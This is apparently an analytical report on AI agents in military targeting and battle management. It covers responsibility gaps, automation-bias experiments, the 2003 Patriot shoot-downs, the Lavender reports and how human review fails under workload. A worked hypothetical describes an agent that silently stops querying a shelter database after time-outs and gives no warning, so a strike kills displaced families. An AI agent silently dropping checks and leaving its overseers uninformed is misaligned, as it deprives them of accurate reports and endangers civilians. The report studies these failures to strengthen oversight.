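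1. Four features make such agents useful. They take the initiative, directing sensors and deciding when to consult a person. They interpret unstructured material such as radio transcripts. They break a goal into sub-goals and reorder these as conditions change. They keep a memory that alters how they treat new reports.

2. Each feature moves authority from people to the agent. It is the agent that settles how much evidence is enough and what the commander's intent means in new conditions. A written rule about when to ask a human does not prevent this, because the language model interprets the rule.

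3. People want human judgement in the kill chain for different purposes, such as safety, responsibility, dignity and stable institutions. All of these require a minimum: human judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.

4. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely explain why a force struck one target and not another.

5. Where an agent does this work, human judgement therefore falls below the minimum, even if a person is formally present.

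Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future.

Davidovic argues that even when a person takes the final decision, something earlier may explain the outcome. In one example, a prosecutor charges an innocent man because a police officer handed over the evidence against him but left out a video that supported his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but anyone explaining the wrongful charge would point to the omission. The officer with 43 targets is in a position similar to the prosecutor's, because he can reason only about what the agent has selected.

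The argument depends mostly on its third step, which the paper words in two ways. In one passage human judgement must be a key part of the explanation, while in another it need only be a part. An officer who rejects ten entries for good reasons passes the weaker test, since those reasons explain why ten buildings are still standing. An officer who approves every entry in 20 minutes probably fails both tests. How far judgement loses its substance therefore depends partly on what officers do, which the paper does not measure. Experiments on supervisors provide more direct evidence.

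The fourth step also varies from case to case. Davidovic names the intentions behind a mission as the other main driver of outcomes. Those intentions explain most of the decision to strike an airfield that planners have watched for years, but the data explains nearly all of the decision to strike a truck that an agent has just found.

It is also unclear how many existing systems the argument applies to. Davidovic uses Lattice, Anduril's battle-management platform, as her model, but she notes that there is no public evidence of a language-model agent at its centre. She expects such agents to arrive because they suit the work and because the Pentagon has said it wants them.

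### Delegation, filters and limits

Commanders have never read every report. Intelligence officers interpret the reports for them, discard most of what arrives and turn vague intent into tasks. These are the functions that worry Davidovic. If relying on selected evidence makes a commander's judgement meaningless, it did so long before computers. Her analogy has the same problem, because a human withheld the alibi.

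The best answer to the objection is that her minimum concerns human judgement anywhere in the chain, not just the commander's. An analyst who leaves out a report has made a human judgement. The analyst had a duty to get it right, shares much of the commander's training and can be questioned or punished afterwards. If an agent leaves out the report, there may be no human judgement behind that choice. The objection therefore does not defeat the argument, but it changes what is at stake. The commander was never close to the raw facts, but by using an agent the force loses a person who can answer for how they were interpreted.

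Software has also long filtered what commanders and pilots see. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) already discussed research on cockpits in which a computer would fuse radar data and show the pilot icons marked friend or foe. Davidovic replies that engineers fixed the thresholds of such systems beforehand, including the point at which they stop and request human input. An agent can adjust its thresholds as it operates. If it has stored the fact that tree shade changed a vehicle's apparent colour last time, it may accept lower confidence this time.

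This difference is real for initiative but smaller for interpretation. Nobody chose the features a trained image classifier uses to recognise a missile launcher either, and Davidovic concedes that opacity is an old problem. Her minimum requirement would probably rule out some recognition software already in military use, unless people check its output independently.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, makes a related criticism that does not rely on language models. She argues that putting a person at the end of a decision gives only the appearance of control and diverts attention from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. She sees human agency as shared between people and machines along a spectrum, not lost, and some working practices leave people more of it than others do. That account fits decades of gradual automation better than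 a single threshold below which judgement stops counting.

Schraagen argues that people control a weapon through the boundaries they set while planning, so its freedom to select and engage targets depends on choices they have already made. Boardman and McNeish likewise count advance restrictions on time, place and behaviour as a form of control. Such restrictions may be the only option when communications fail or events move too fast for anyone to intervene, but planners must then foresee the moral and legal problems that could arise.

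A limit that the agent interprets for itself gives little protection, for the reason given in the second step of the argument. A limit in ordinary code gives more protection because no language model interprets it, and Davidovic recommends components of this kind. If the agent has no permission to alter the approved list, it can only propose changes, and a person must decide on all twelve additions and nine removals. Such components restrict what the agent can do, but they can't make it notice the one report that matters, so the officer could have complete control of the list and still not know that a shelter opened in a warehouse at one in the morning.

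Other people can exercise judgement earlier, during development and testing. Davidovic accepts that this is sometimes enough, but she argues that an agent's shifting sub-goals and changing memory put too much distance between those people and a particular strike. She is also sceptical of supervision while the agent works, because the volume and speed of its work would require another AI system to supervise it. The people above that system would be judging whether the agents performed as expected rather than whether the target was right.

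The Oslo argument is therefore strongest against agents that select the evidence and revise the product without showing anyone what they left out. It is weaker against an agent that must propose each change with the evidence for and against it, provided officers have time to read that evidence. Davidovic does not expect governments to ban even the first kind of agent. She advises them to stop treating human sign-off as the main safeguard where it has no effect, to develop better tests, and to limit how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome.

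### Gaps and crumple zones

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, makes this link part of the concept, describing meaningful human control as the right kind of control to avoid "responsibility gaps", in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system did.

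Sparrow gave the classic argument that such gaps will arise. He starts from the premise that fighting a just war requires being able to hold someone responsible for each death. He argues that we owe enemies and their families at least that much respect, and that the laws of war could hardly work without such responsibility. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft made no targeting error and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow considers who might be held responsible.

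The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong people. The more the system learns from experience, the less its programmers can predict or control what it does, and at some point blaming them is like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

A commander who sends the machine accepts a risk, much as an artillery officer accepts that shells go astray. Sparrow thinks this is enough to hold the commander responsible for what existing weapons do. He thinks holding her responsible becomes unfair as machines really come to choose their own targets, because she would then face punishment for decisions she did not control.

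Punishing a machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that moves us morally. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have too much autonomy for their commanders to control them fully but too little to bear the blame themselves. An army that uses these weapons must therefore be unfair either to the victims, by punishing no one, or to the officer it punishes.

The case depends on a machine with something like its own desires and values, and Sparrow does not claim that such machines exist. His argument matters even if today's agents lack these, because he adds that a version of the problem arises whenever people rely crucially on information from an AI. If the pilot's icons are wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame, and the same is true of the officer if the overnight list is wrong.

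In practice, institutions usually blame someone even when responsibility is unclear. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Boardman and McNeish apply it to people whom a military includes mainly to satisfy policy. Sparrow fears that nobody can fairly be blamed, while Elish is concerned that somebody will be blamed anyway. The two problems often occur together, because when responsibility is hard to assign, the last person to press a button is the easiest to find.

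Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Simpson and Müller argue that some lethal malfunctions by robots could be permissible, based on the tolerance for malfunction that applies to a technology. If they are right, a death within a justified tolerance is a tragedy for which no one is to blame, as some deaths from ordinary weapons are, and the main responsibility lies with whoever set the tolerance. Robillard (2017), in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong*, holds that there are "no killer robots, just us". This seems right for present agents in one respect, because people choose the agents' permissions and sources and how much time officers get to check them. But any one person may not have understood how those choices would combine.

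### The reply from command responsibility

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among people at different ranks. A general who sets careless rules, a staff officer who ignores a warning and a soldier who fires at the wrong house can each be held responsible for their own part, even if no one person controlled the whole event.

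Tracing is stricter than Schulzke's approach. If ten people each understand a tenth of an agent and accept a tenth of the responsibility, none of them satisfies Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition. They are this strict because tracing is meant to ensure that somebody can see the danger in time to prevent it, as well as to identify someone to blame. Schulzke's approach may be good enough for assigning blame afterwards, but it does less to prevent harm.

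Command responsibility has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday use. It makes superiors criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fit AI agents, because an agent has no guilty mind and so cannot commit a crime. Lawyers would look instead at the commander's own conduct. She has a duty to take feasible precautions, which includes verifying targets.

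The three tests are still useful as questions about her conduct. Could she have restricted or stopped the agent? Should she have known that it was skipping a database? Did she do anything about it?

Most mistaken strikes would not lead to a conviction in any case, since war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lacked knowledge and control is unfair and hard to do in court. Civil liability can require much less, and sometimes causing the harm is enough. The claim that accountability needs meaningful control is therefore persuasive for punishment but too strong for compensation. The GGE on LAWS draft affirms that states and individuals remain accountable at all times, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Russia and the United States are among the governments that consider existing law sufficient,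 while others see gaps in it, as the chair told Reuters in a report that ThePrint carried.

### Who could answer for one strike

Suppose one of the agent's twelve additions was a warehouse where a shelter for displaced families had opened at one o'clock. At ten past three, the agent classed the warehouse as an ammunition store because of the trucks outside, which had brought the families. The shelter was listed in the shelter database, but the agent had stopped querying that database after several time-outs. The officer approved the list at ten to seven, and the strike killed people in the shelter.

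| Person | Possible grounds for responsibility | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | She let the list change overnight without review and allowed 20 minutes to check it | Her staff told her that the agent consulted every database |
| Operator who approved the list | He overlooked a visible warning or did not ask for more time | He had 28 seconds per target, and the screen did not show the failed queries |
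| Developer | The company knew about the time-outs and did not warn the army, or designed the agent to continue silently | The manual disclosed the behaviour |
| Tester | The test team never tried the agent with a missing database | The army changed the model after the test, or did not ask for such a test |
| Purchaser | The programme office bought the agent without requiring alerts, logs or a new test after changes | No rule required them, and the contract restricted what the office could inspect |

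Several of these people could be responsible at once, and small changes in the facts would change how much blame each bears. If the manual disclosed the time-outs, much of the developer's responsibility passes to the people who bought and used the agent. If the screen showed a red warning beside the warehouse, the officer's conduct is much harder to defend. On the facts as given, the commander bears the most responsibility, because both the unreviewed changes and the 20 minutes were her choices. She would have a strong defence if she had asked the right question about the databases and received a wrong answer.

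The officer is the least blameworthy of the people who handled the list and the easiest to identify. The draft of the GGE on LAWS requires states to have effective ways to investigate possible violations of the law, but it covers weapons, not agents like this one. Without a log of the failed queries, the only clear record of a human decision that investigators find may be the officer's approval at ten to seven.

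## How well people supervise automated systems

An officer who approves 43 targets in 20 minutes is a safeguard only if he would notice a wrong one. Psychologists have studied how people supervise automated systems for decades, at first mostly in aircraft cockpits. Their best-known finding is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, is called algorithm aversion.

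Supervision also fails because people's attention drops when nothing happens for hours, they lose skills they no longer practise, and they often have too little time or independent information to disagree with the machine.

### Experiments on reviewing AI advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to classify each as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could switch answers. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

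In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to settle the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, including trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but this description made almost no difference to the public.

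The result is encouraging, but it covers only errors of commission and, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show that military training made the difference. Their other main finding, that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, is doubtful because the analysis seems to include cadets who had already given the answer that the AI recommended and had nothing to switch. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, so including every round with advice would give about 519 trials, close to the 516 in the analysis.

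In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), a study by Lancaster University and Britain's defence laboratory, Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. They gave participants guidance, half of which was wrong. Participants followed AI guidance 76 per cent of the time when it was correct and 45 per cent when it was wrong, so they could partly tell the two apart. Their overall accuracy was still 66 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for people in an earlier study who had no guidance. Participants who said they always used the guidance did worst.

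An earlier experiment, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), found much greater deference. In a simulation, 135 people played drone operators. They saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance.

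The gap between 8 and 58 per cent probably has much to do with what people could check, since a supervisor with no evidence of his own has little reason to reject a machine's confident answer. The cadets could compare the aircraft's features with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a picture shown for two-thirds of a second, and their average confidence in their first answer was 55 out of 100.

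Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. A meta-analysis of a small set of medical studies, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that wrong computer advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 per cent.

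### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample in the West Point study came from a larger survey experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, familiarity with the subject, and experience with programming and AI products.

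People with the least background switched to the AI's answer about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with some background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know.

Because the advice was right or wrong at random, switching did not always mean making an error. The researchers also didn't teach anyone about AI, so the curve can't show what a course would do. But the peak lies close to the average score, which is a warning for forces that plan to prepare staff with a short introduction to AI. Very few people were knowledgeable about AI, with only 25 answering both quiz questions correctly.

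### Reviewing an agent's work

These experiments involve one answer at a time, whereas an agent takes many steps, any of which may contain the mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm supervise an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the person and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

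The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People often defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. The samples are tiny, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

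How well people supervise also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labelled data and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that users who face constant confirmation prompts begin to approve them without looking. It adds that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue on purpose.

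*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment on spotting undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection when people were alert. With the software, tired participants detected threats about as well as before, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

Working with a faulty AI may also reduce people's own skill. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. If a commander switches off a faulty agent and gives its work to the people who supervised it, they may therefore repeat some of its mistakes.

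### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it waits for an operator to authorise a shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode.

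On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew's radar had displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply, according to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary. The crew then fired under its self-defence rules.

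Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. FlightGlobal reported that the battery was operating on its own because parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The ministry's inquiry found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that they lacked practice in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

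Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. This was meant to give people a chance to check again before firing. Some days later, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who wanted only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries under the headquarters were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile but found a US Navy F-18. The pilot, Nathan White, died instantly, The Register (2004) reported.

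The second case is more troubling because the Army had already added a human step, and the person who carried it out did not know, or did not remember, what it would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding him. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army taught them.

The crews were also watching for a few missiles among many friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a count of nine ballistic-missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If a system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Almost a third of all alarms would then be false, even though the system was right about friendly aircraft 99.99 per cent of the time. A crew told only how reliable the system is will not expect so many of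 its alarms to be false.

Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's later review, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can stay alert under such conditions, and thinks a poorly trained crew is no real check on the machine. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. Hawley found that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

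*Machine Failing* (2024) puts much of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. Operators usually see a system late, when changing it is expensive. Hawley recalled that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect could change its settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. On this view, better supervisors would have helped, but buyers and designers had already made their task harder than necessary.

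### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Guardian reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. At one stage it had marked 37,000 potential targets (McKernan and Davies, *‘The machine did it coldly’*, 2024). The magazine relied on six anonymous intelligence officers, one of whom said staff treated the output as if "it were a human decision" (SiliconANGLE, *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza*, 2024). Another officer said, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target" (UPI, 2024). The officers said the check mostly consisted of confirming that the target was a man, but Fortune (2024), which reported their accounts, could not verify them. According to +972, the IDF accepted a misidentification rate of about 10 per cent (RUSI, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI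 in Gaza*).

The IDF calls it "completely false" that its systems select strike targets autonomously or that it uses them unlawfully. In a reply quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. A spokesman told reporters that analysts must examine each target independently and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve each one.

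The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. Two people can approve a target in 20 seconds each, and the IDF's denial of autonomous target selection leaves open how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. That is a serious objection to the idea that the software forced the pace, but an officer could still have chosen to spend only 20 seconds.

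The public evidence for very short reviews is the testimony of a few unnamed officers, without logs. The experiments make this testimony credible, but it can't show how common such reviews were. Workload alone would not explain them. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 2,470 hours at four minutes each, and ten analysts could finish the longer checks in six or seven ordinary working weeks. The officers also told +972 that most people on the list were of little importance, which may have mattered as much as the length of the list.

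### What a team of reviewers can catch

Suppose an agent makes 60 proposals an hour and a proper check takes four minutes. Checking them all takes 240 minutes of work every hour, which fully occupies four reviewers and leaves no time for a hard case or a break. If the agent speeds up to 75 proposals an hour, either the queue grows by 15 an hour or the average check shrinks to 3 minutes 12 seconds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure.

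If 5 per cent of 1,000 proposals are wrong and reviewers catch half of those 50 errors, 25 wrong proposals pass. If a second team checks everything again and catches half of the remaining errors, 12 or 13 pass.

That improvement depends on the reviewers having their own sources. If 30 of the 50 errors come from an out-of-date database that the reviewers also use, they will confirm those errors instead of exposing them. They catch half of the other 20, so 40 wrong proposals pass. In general, *N* × *e* × [1 − *c*(1 − *s*)] errors pass one review, where *N* is the number of proposals, *e* is the error rate, *c* is the share of detectable errors that a reviewer catches, and *s* is the share of errors that come from data the reviewer also uses.

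| Errors that come from shared data | Errors passing one review | Errors passing two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 12.5 |
| 60% | 40 | 35 |
| All | 50 | 50 |

When reviewers share 60 per cent of their errors, doubling the staff stops only five more mistakes. One reviewer with an independent source would do better than two teams without one. In the overnight example, a colleague who rechecked the warehouse against the agent's own summary would have found no shelter there either.

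### Which remedies have evidence behind them

There is some evidence that training helps. The West Point results are consistent with this, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports experiments in which people picked up less of an AI's bias after a warning about its errors. The radiologists show the limits of training, since even those with long experience got more than half of the cases wrong. Hawley wants training built on difficult cases, because drills prepare crews only for the situations they include.

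Forced delay is popular with policymakers. ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers and an exemption for urgent defence. It bases the number partly on research with drivers, who gain little awareness of a situation in under three seconds and little more after about seven. ARI calls the delay necessary but not sufficient. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, according to the inquiry, which is better evidence than ARI's figure of under ten seconds. The officer in Gaza spoke of 20 seconds, so neither case would have broken the rule. Studies also disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias. Waiting is most useful when new information will arrive in the meantime, as it probably would have for the Tornado. Software can impose such pauses.

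Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But participants in the West Point and drone experiments did decide first, and many of the drone operators still reversed their decisions. *Trusting the Tool* also reports that explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase over-reliance.

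The theoretical case is strongest for independent evidence, as the calculation shows, and the difference between the cadets and the drone operators is consistent with it. No experiment described here tested independent evidence in a working headquarters. The evidence also has to be easy to use. People make fewer corrections when correcting takes more effort, so a second database that takes ten minutes to open will not change much.

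Sampling and selective review save labour. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. How much labour this saves depends on how well a system identifies its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems with almost equal accuracy. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. Mistakes that a system makes confidently never reach a reviewer. Random samples can reveal such mistakes and are a good way to measure the error rate, but they are a poor way to stop a particular mistaken strike. If 50 of 1,000 proposals were wrong, a thorough check of 100 chosen at random would find only about five of the errors.

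### Unaided people also make mistakes

These findings compare supervisors with an ideal, but people also make mistakes without AI. The cadets misjudged 23 per cent of practice pictures with no time limit and no AI involved. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. Although *Machine Failing* attributes part of that disaster to the system's design, the case shows that more human intervention is not always safer.

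The experiments may also make supervision look worse than it is, because their advisers were wrong far more often than a useful system would be. But they can instead make it look better, because a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If so, better agents would make fewer mistakes, but their supervisors would catch a smaller share of them.

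Even effective review can block correct proposals. If the four reviewers also reject 5 per cent of the 950 correct proposals, they lose about 48 good ones to stop 25 bad ones. That may be worthwhile for planned strikes, since a force can usually return to a missed target but cannot undo the killing of a family. It may be disastrous against a salvo of ballistic missiles, where Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation because people are too slow to help.

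## Dividing work between people and machines

How hard it is to supervise an AI agent depends largely on how designers divide the job between software and people, and on what they let those people see. Armed forces discuss these decisions as part of human–machine teaming, which means arranging work so that people and machines depend on each other to complete a task. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) lists four elements of teaming: the people, the machines, their interactions and the interfaces they use. A familiar example is the "loyal wingman", in which one pilot directs several uncrewed aircraft. The paper also includes software with no physical form, which covers most AI agents.

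Teaming differs from supervision and from replacing staff, though a force can use the same system in all three ways without changing the software. Suppose that in the resupply job a sergeant phones in the missing stock figure, the agent works out the routes, and the officer picks one because he knows the road. They are a team because each needs the others. If the agent does everything and the officer only approves the result, he is supervising it. If the army then cuts his post because he never rejects anything, the agent has replaced him. The Maven cell of about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000, so it looks like replacement to anyone counting posts, though the people who work in it see it as teaming.

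People and machines can interact often without working as a team. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) proposes a formal test, illustrated with a cooking task. One cook's help is "constructive" if the item handed over ends up in the finished dish and the two cooks are not merely passing it back and forth. By this standard, an agent and an analyst who exchange the same report five times without adding anything have not cooperated.

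### Teammate or tool

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) wanted robots to work less like remote-controlled tools or independent automatons and more like interdependent teammates. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) recounts a later argument by Johnson and Alonso Vera that machines do not gain this ability simply by becoming more capable, so engineers have to build in "teaming competence". For example, an agent that calculates excellent routes is still hard to work with if it can't show which roads it ruled out.

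Nichols, who wants subordinates instead of teammates, cites a British officer who suggested promoting a robot to corporal, with people under its command.

The main argument for calling an agent a tool is that it can't bear responsibility. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) also argue that moral reasoning requires a theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people think, intend and suffer, and that current AI lacks it. They still call their preferred arrangement human–machine teaming, by which they mean that AI supports human judgement without replacing it.

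The two sides are mostly answering different questions, so the same agent can be a teammate to the person designing its display and a tool to the court deciding who was at fault. The Air Force's aim fits this division. It wants an AI staff officer that drafts plans and makes recommendations, but no AI commander that orders lethal force, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The word "teammate" carries a practical risk, because people expect a colleague to speak up when something is wrong, and the agent that stopped querying the shelter database gave no warning.

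### Fixed lists and shifting workloads

The oldest method of dividing work is a list of what each side does better. The most famous one appeared in a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. On this list, people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, exercising judgement, and storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts. Machines were better at quick responses, repetitive work, calculation and doing many things at once. Engineers nicknamed the approach HABA-MABA, for "humans are better at, machines are better at".

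Such a list goes out of date. In a 2025 Air Force trial, officers and software received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages, and the officers often forgot or misremembered the contents under pressure. "The computer does not forget," the colonel in charge told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). Fitts had assigned that kind of memory to people. Updating the list would correct that entry but leave a deeper fault, because the list would still compare people and machines as if each worked alone. Most headquarters jobs include some steps that suit a machine and others that suit a person, and the list doesn't show how to connect them.

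Adaptive allocation moves tasks between people and machines as conditions change. Software might take over ranking targets when an operator's queue grows too long, then return the job when the queue shrinks. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) describes an experimental set-up that comes close to this. A person and an AI agent each fly a simulated aircraft in search of targets. In automatic mode, the agent sets its own priorities, using the damage to its aircraft and the number of hostile targets nearby to decide whether to look for weapons as well as targets. The person can instead set the priorities and leave the agent to search, or override it and send it to a particular point. A fully adaptive version would also track the person's workload and change modes by itself.

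Adaptive allocation is attractive in a job that alternates between boredom and panic. But a busy operator can easily miss that the software has taken over a task, and one who gets a half-finished task back needs time to work out its state. Such confusion contributed to the second Patriot shoot-down of 2003. Adaptive allocation therefore needs a display that clearly shows each transfer and a rule about who may refuse one.

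### Coactive design

Coactive design starts from the interdependence between people and machines. IHMC (2017), the Florida research institute where Johnson worked, defines interdependence as the complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage "required or opportunistic dependencies in joint activity". A dependency is required if one party can't do the job without the other, and opportunistic if one party could manage alone but would do better with help. Fixed lists tend to miss opportunistic dependencies because they assign each task to only one side.

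Designers break a job into subtasks, ask who can perform each one and who can support the performer, and colour-code the answers. For a performer, green means able to do the subtask alone, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means needing help, and red means unable. For a supporter, the colours show whether help would improve efficiency, improve reliability, be essential or be impossible.

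Each dependency creates requirements for the interface, which *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) sets out under three headings. Observability means people and machines can see the relevant parts of each other's status and share knowledge of the task and surroundings. Predictability means each can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does. All three apply to both people and machines, so the machine must also be able to see what the people are doing.

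Designers then choose which dependencies to support, build the features, test them with users, revise the analysis and repeat the cycle. The institute's team used this method to design its operator interface for the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a Pentagon contest for disaster-response robots, in which it came second. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) still applies the method to the interfaces for writing and supervising a robot's behaviour. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) shows the analysis for a robot that approaches and opens a door, with arrows showing the flow of information and colours marking the points where the process usually fails.

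Adding up colour ratings can hide a task that a team member can't do. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) scores the colours from three for green to zero for red and totals them for each team member. Over five subtasks, an agent with four greens and a red would get 12 points and a person with four yellows and a green would get 11, even though the agent can't do one of the subtasks. The *Design Trajectory Map* criticises coactive design for neglecting robustness and security. This is a serious gap in war, because an enemy who feeds false signals into a shared display misleads both the person and the machine.

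### A targeting cell, subtask by subtask

Suppose an enemy air-defence radar switches on near the planned route of a refuelling tanker. A cell has an intelligence analyst, a battle manager, a legal adviser, a commander and an agent that can query sensor and aircraft databases. The table divides the job by the third method. Its middle steps follow three decisions that the Air Force has tried to automate: which actions are possible, which weapon suits each action, and what else the plan needs.

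| Subtask | Who can do it and who can help | What people must see | What they must be able to predict | What they must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the radar | Agent, not fully reliable; the analyst improves reliability | Which sensors reported, when, and which queries failed | How the agent classifies a signal unlike any it has stored | The classification and the sources used |
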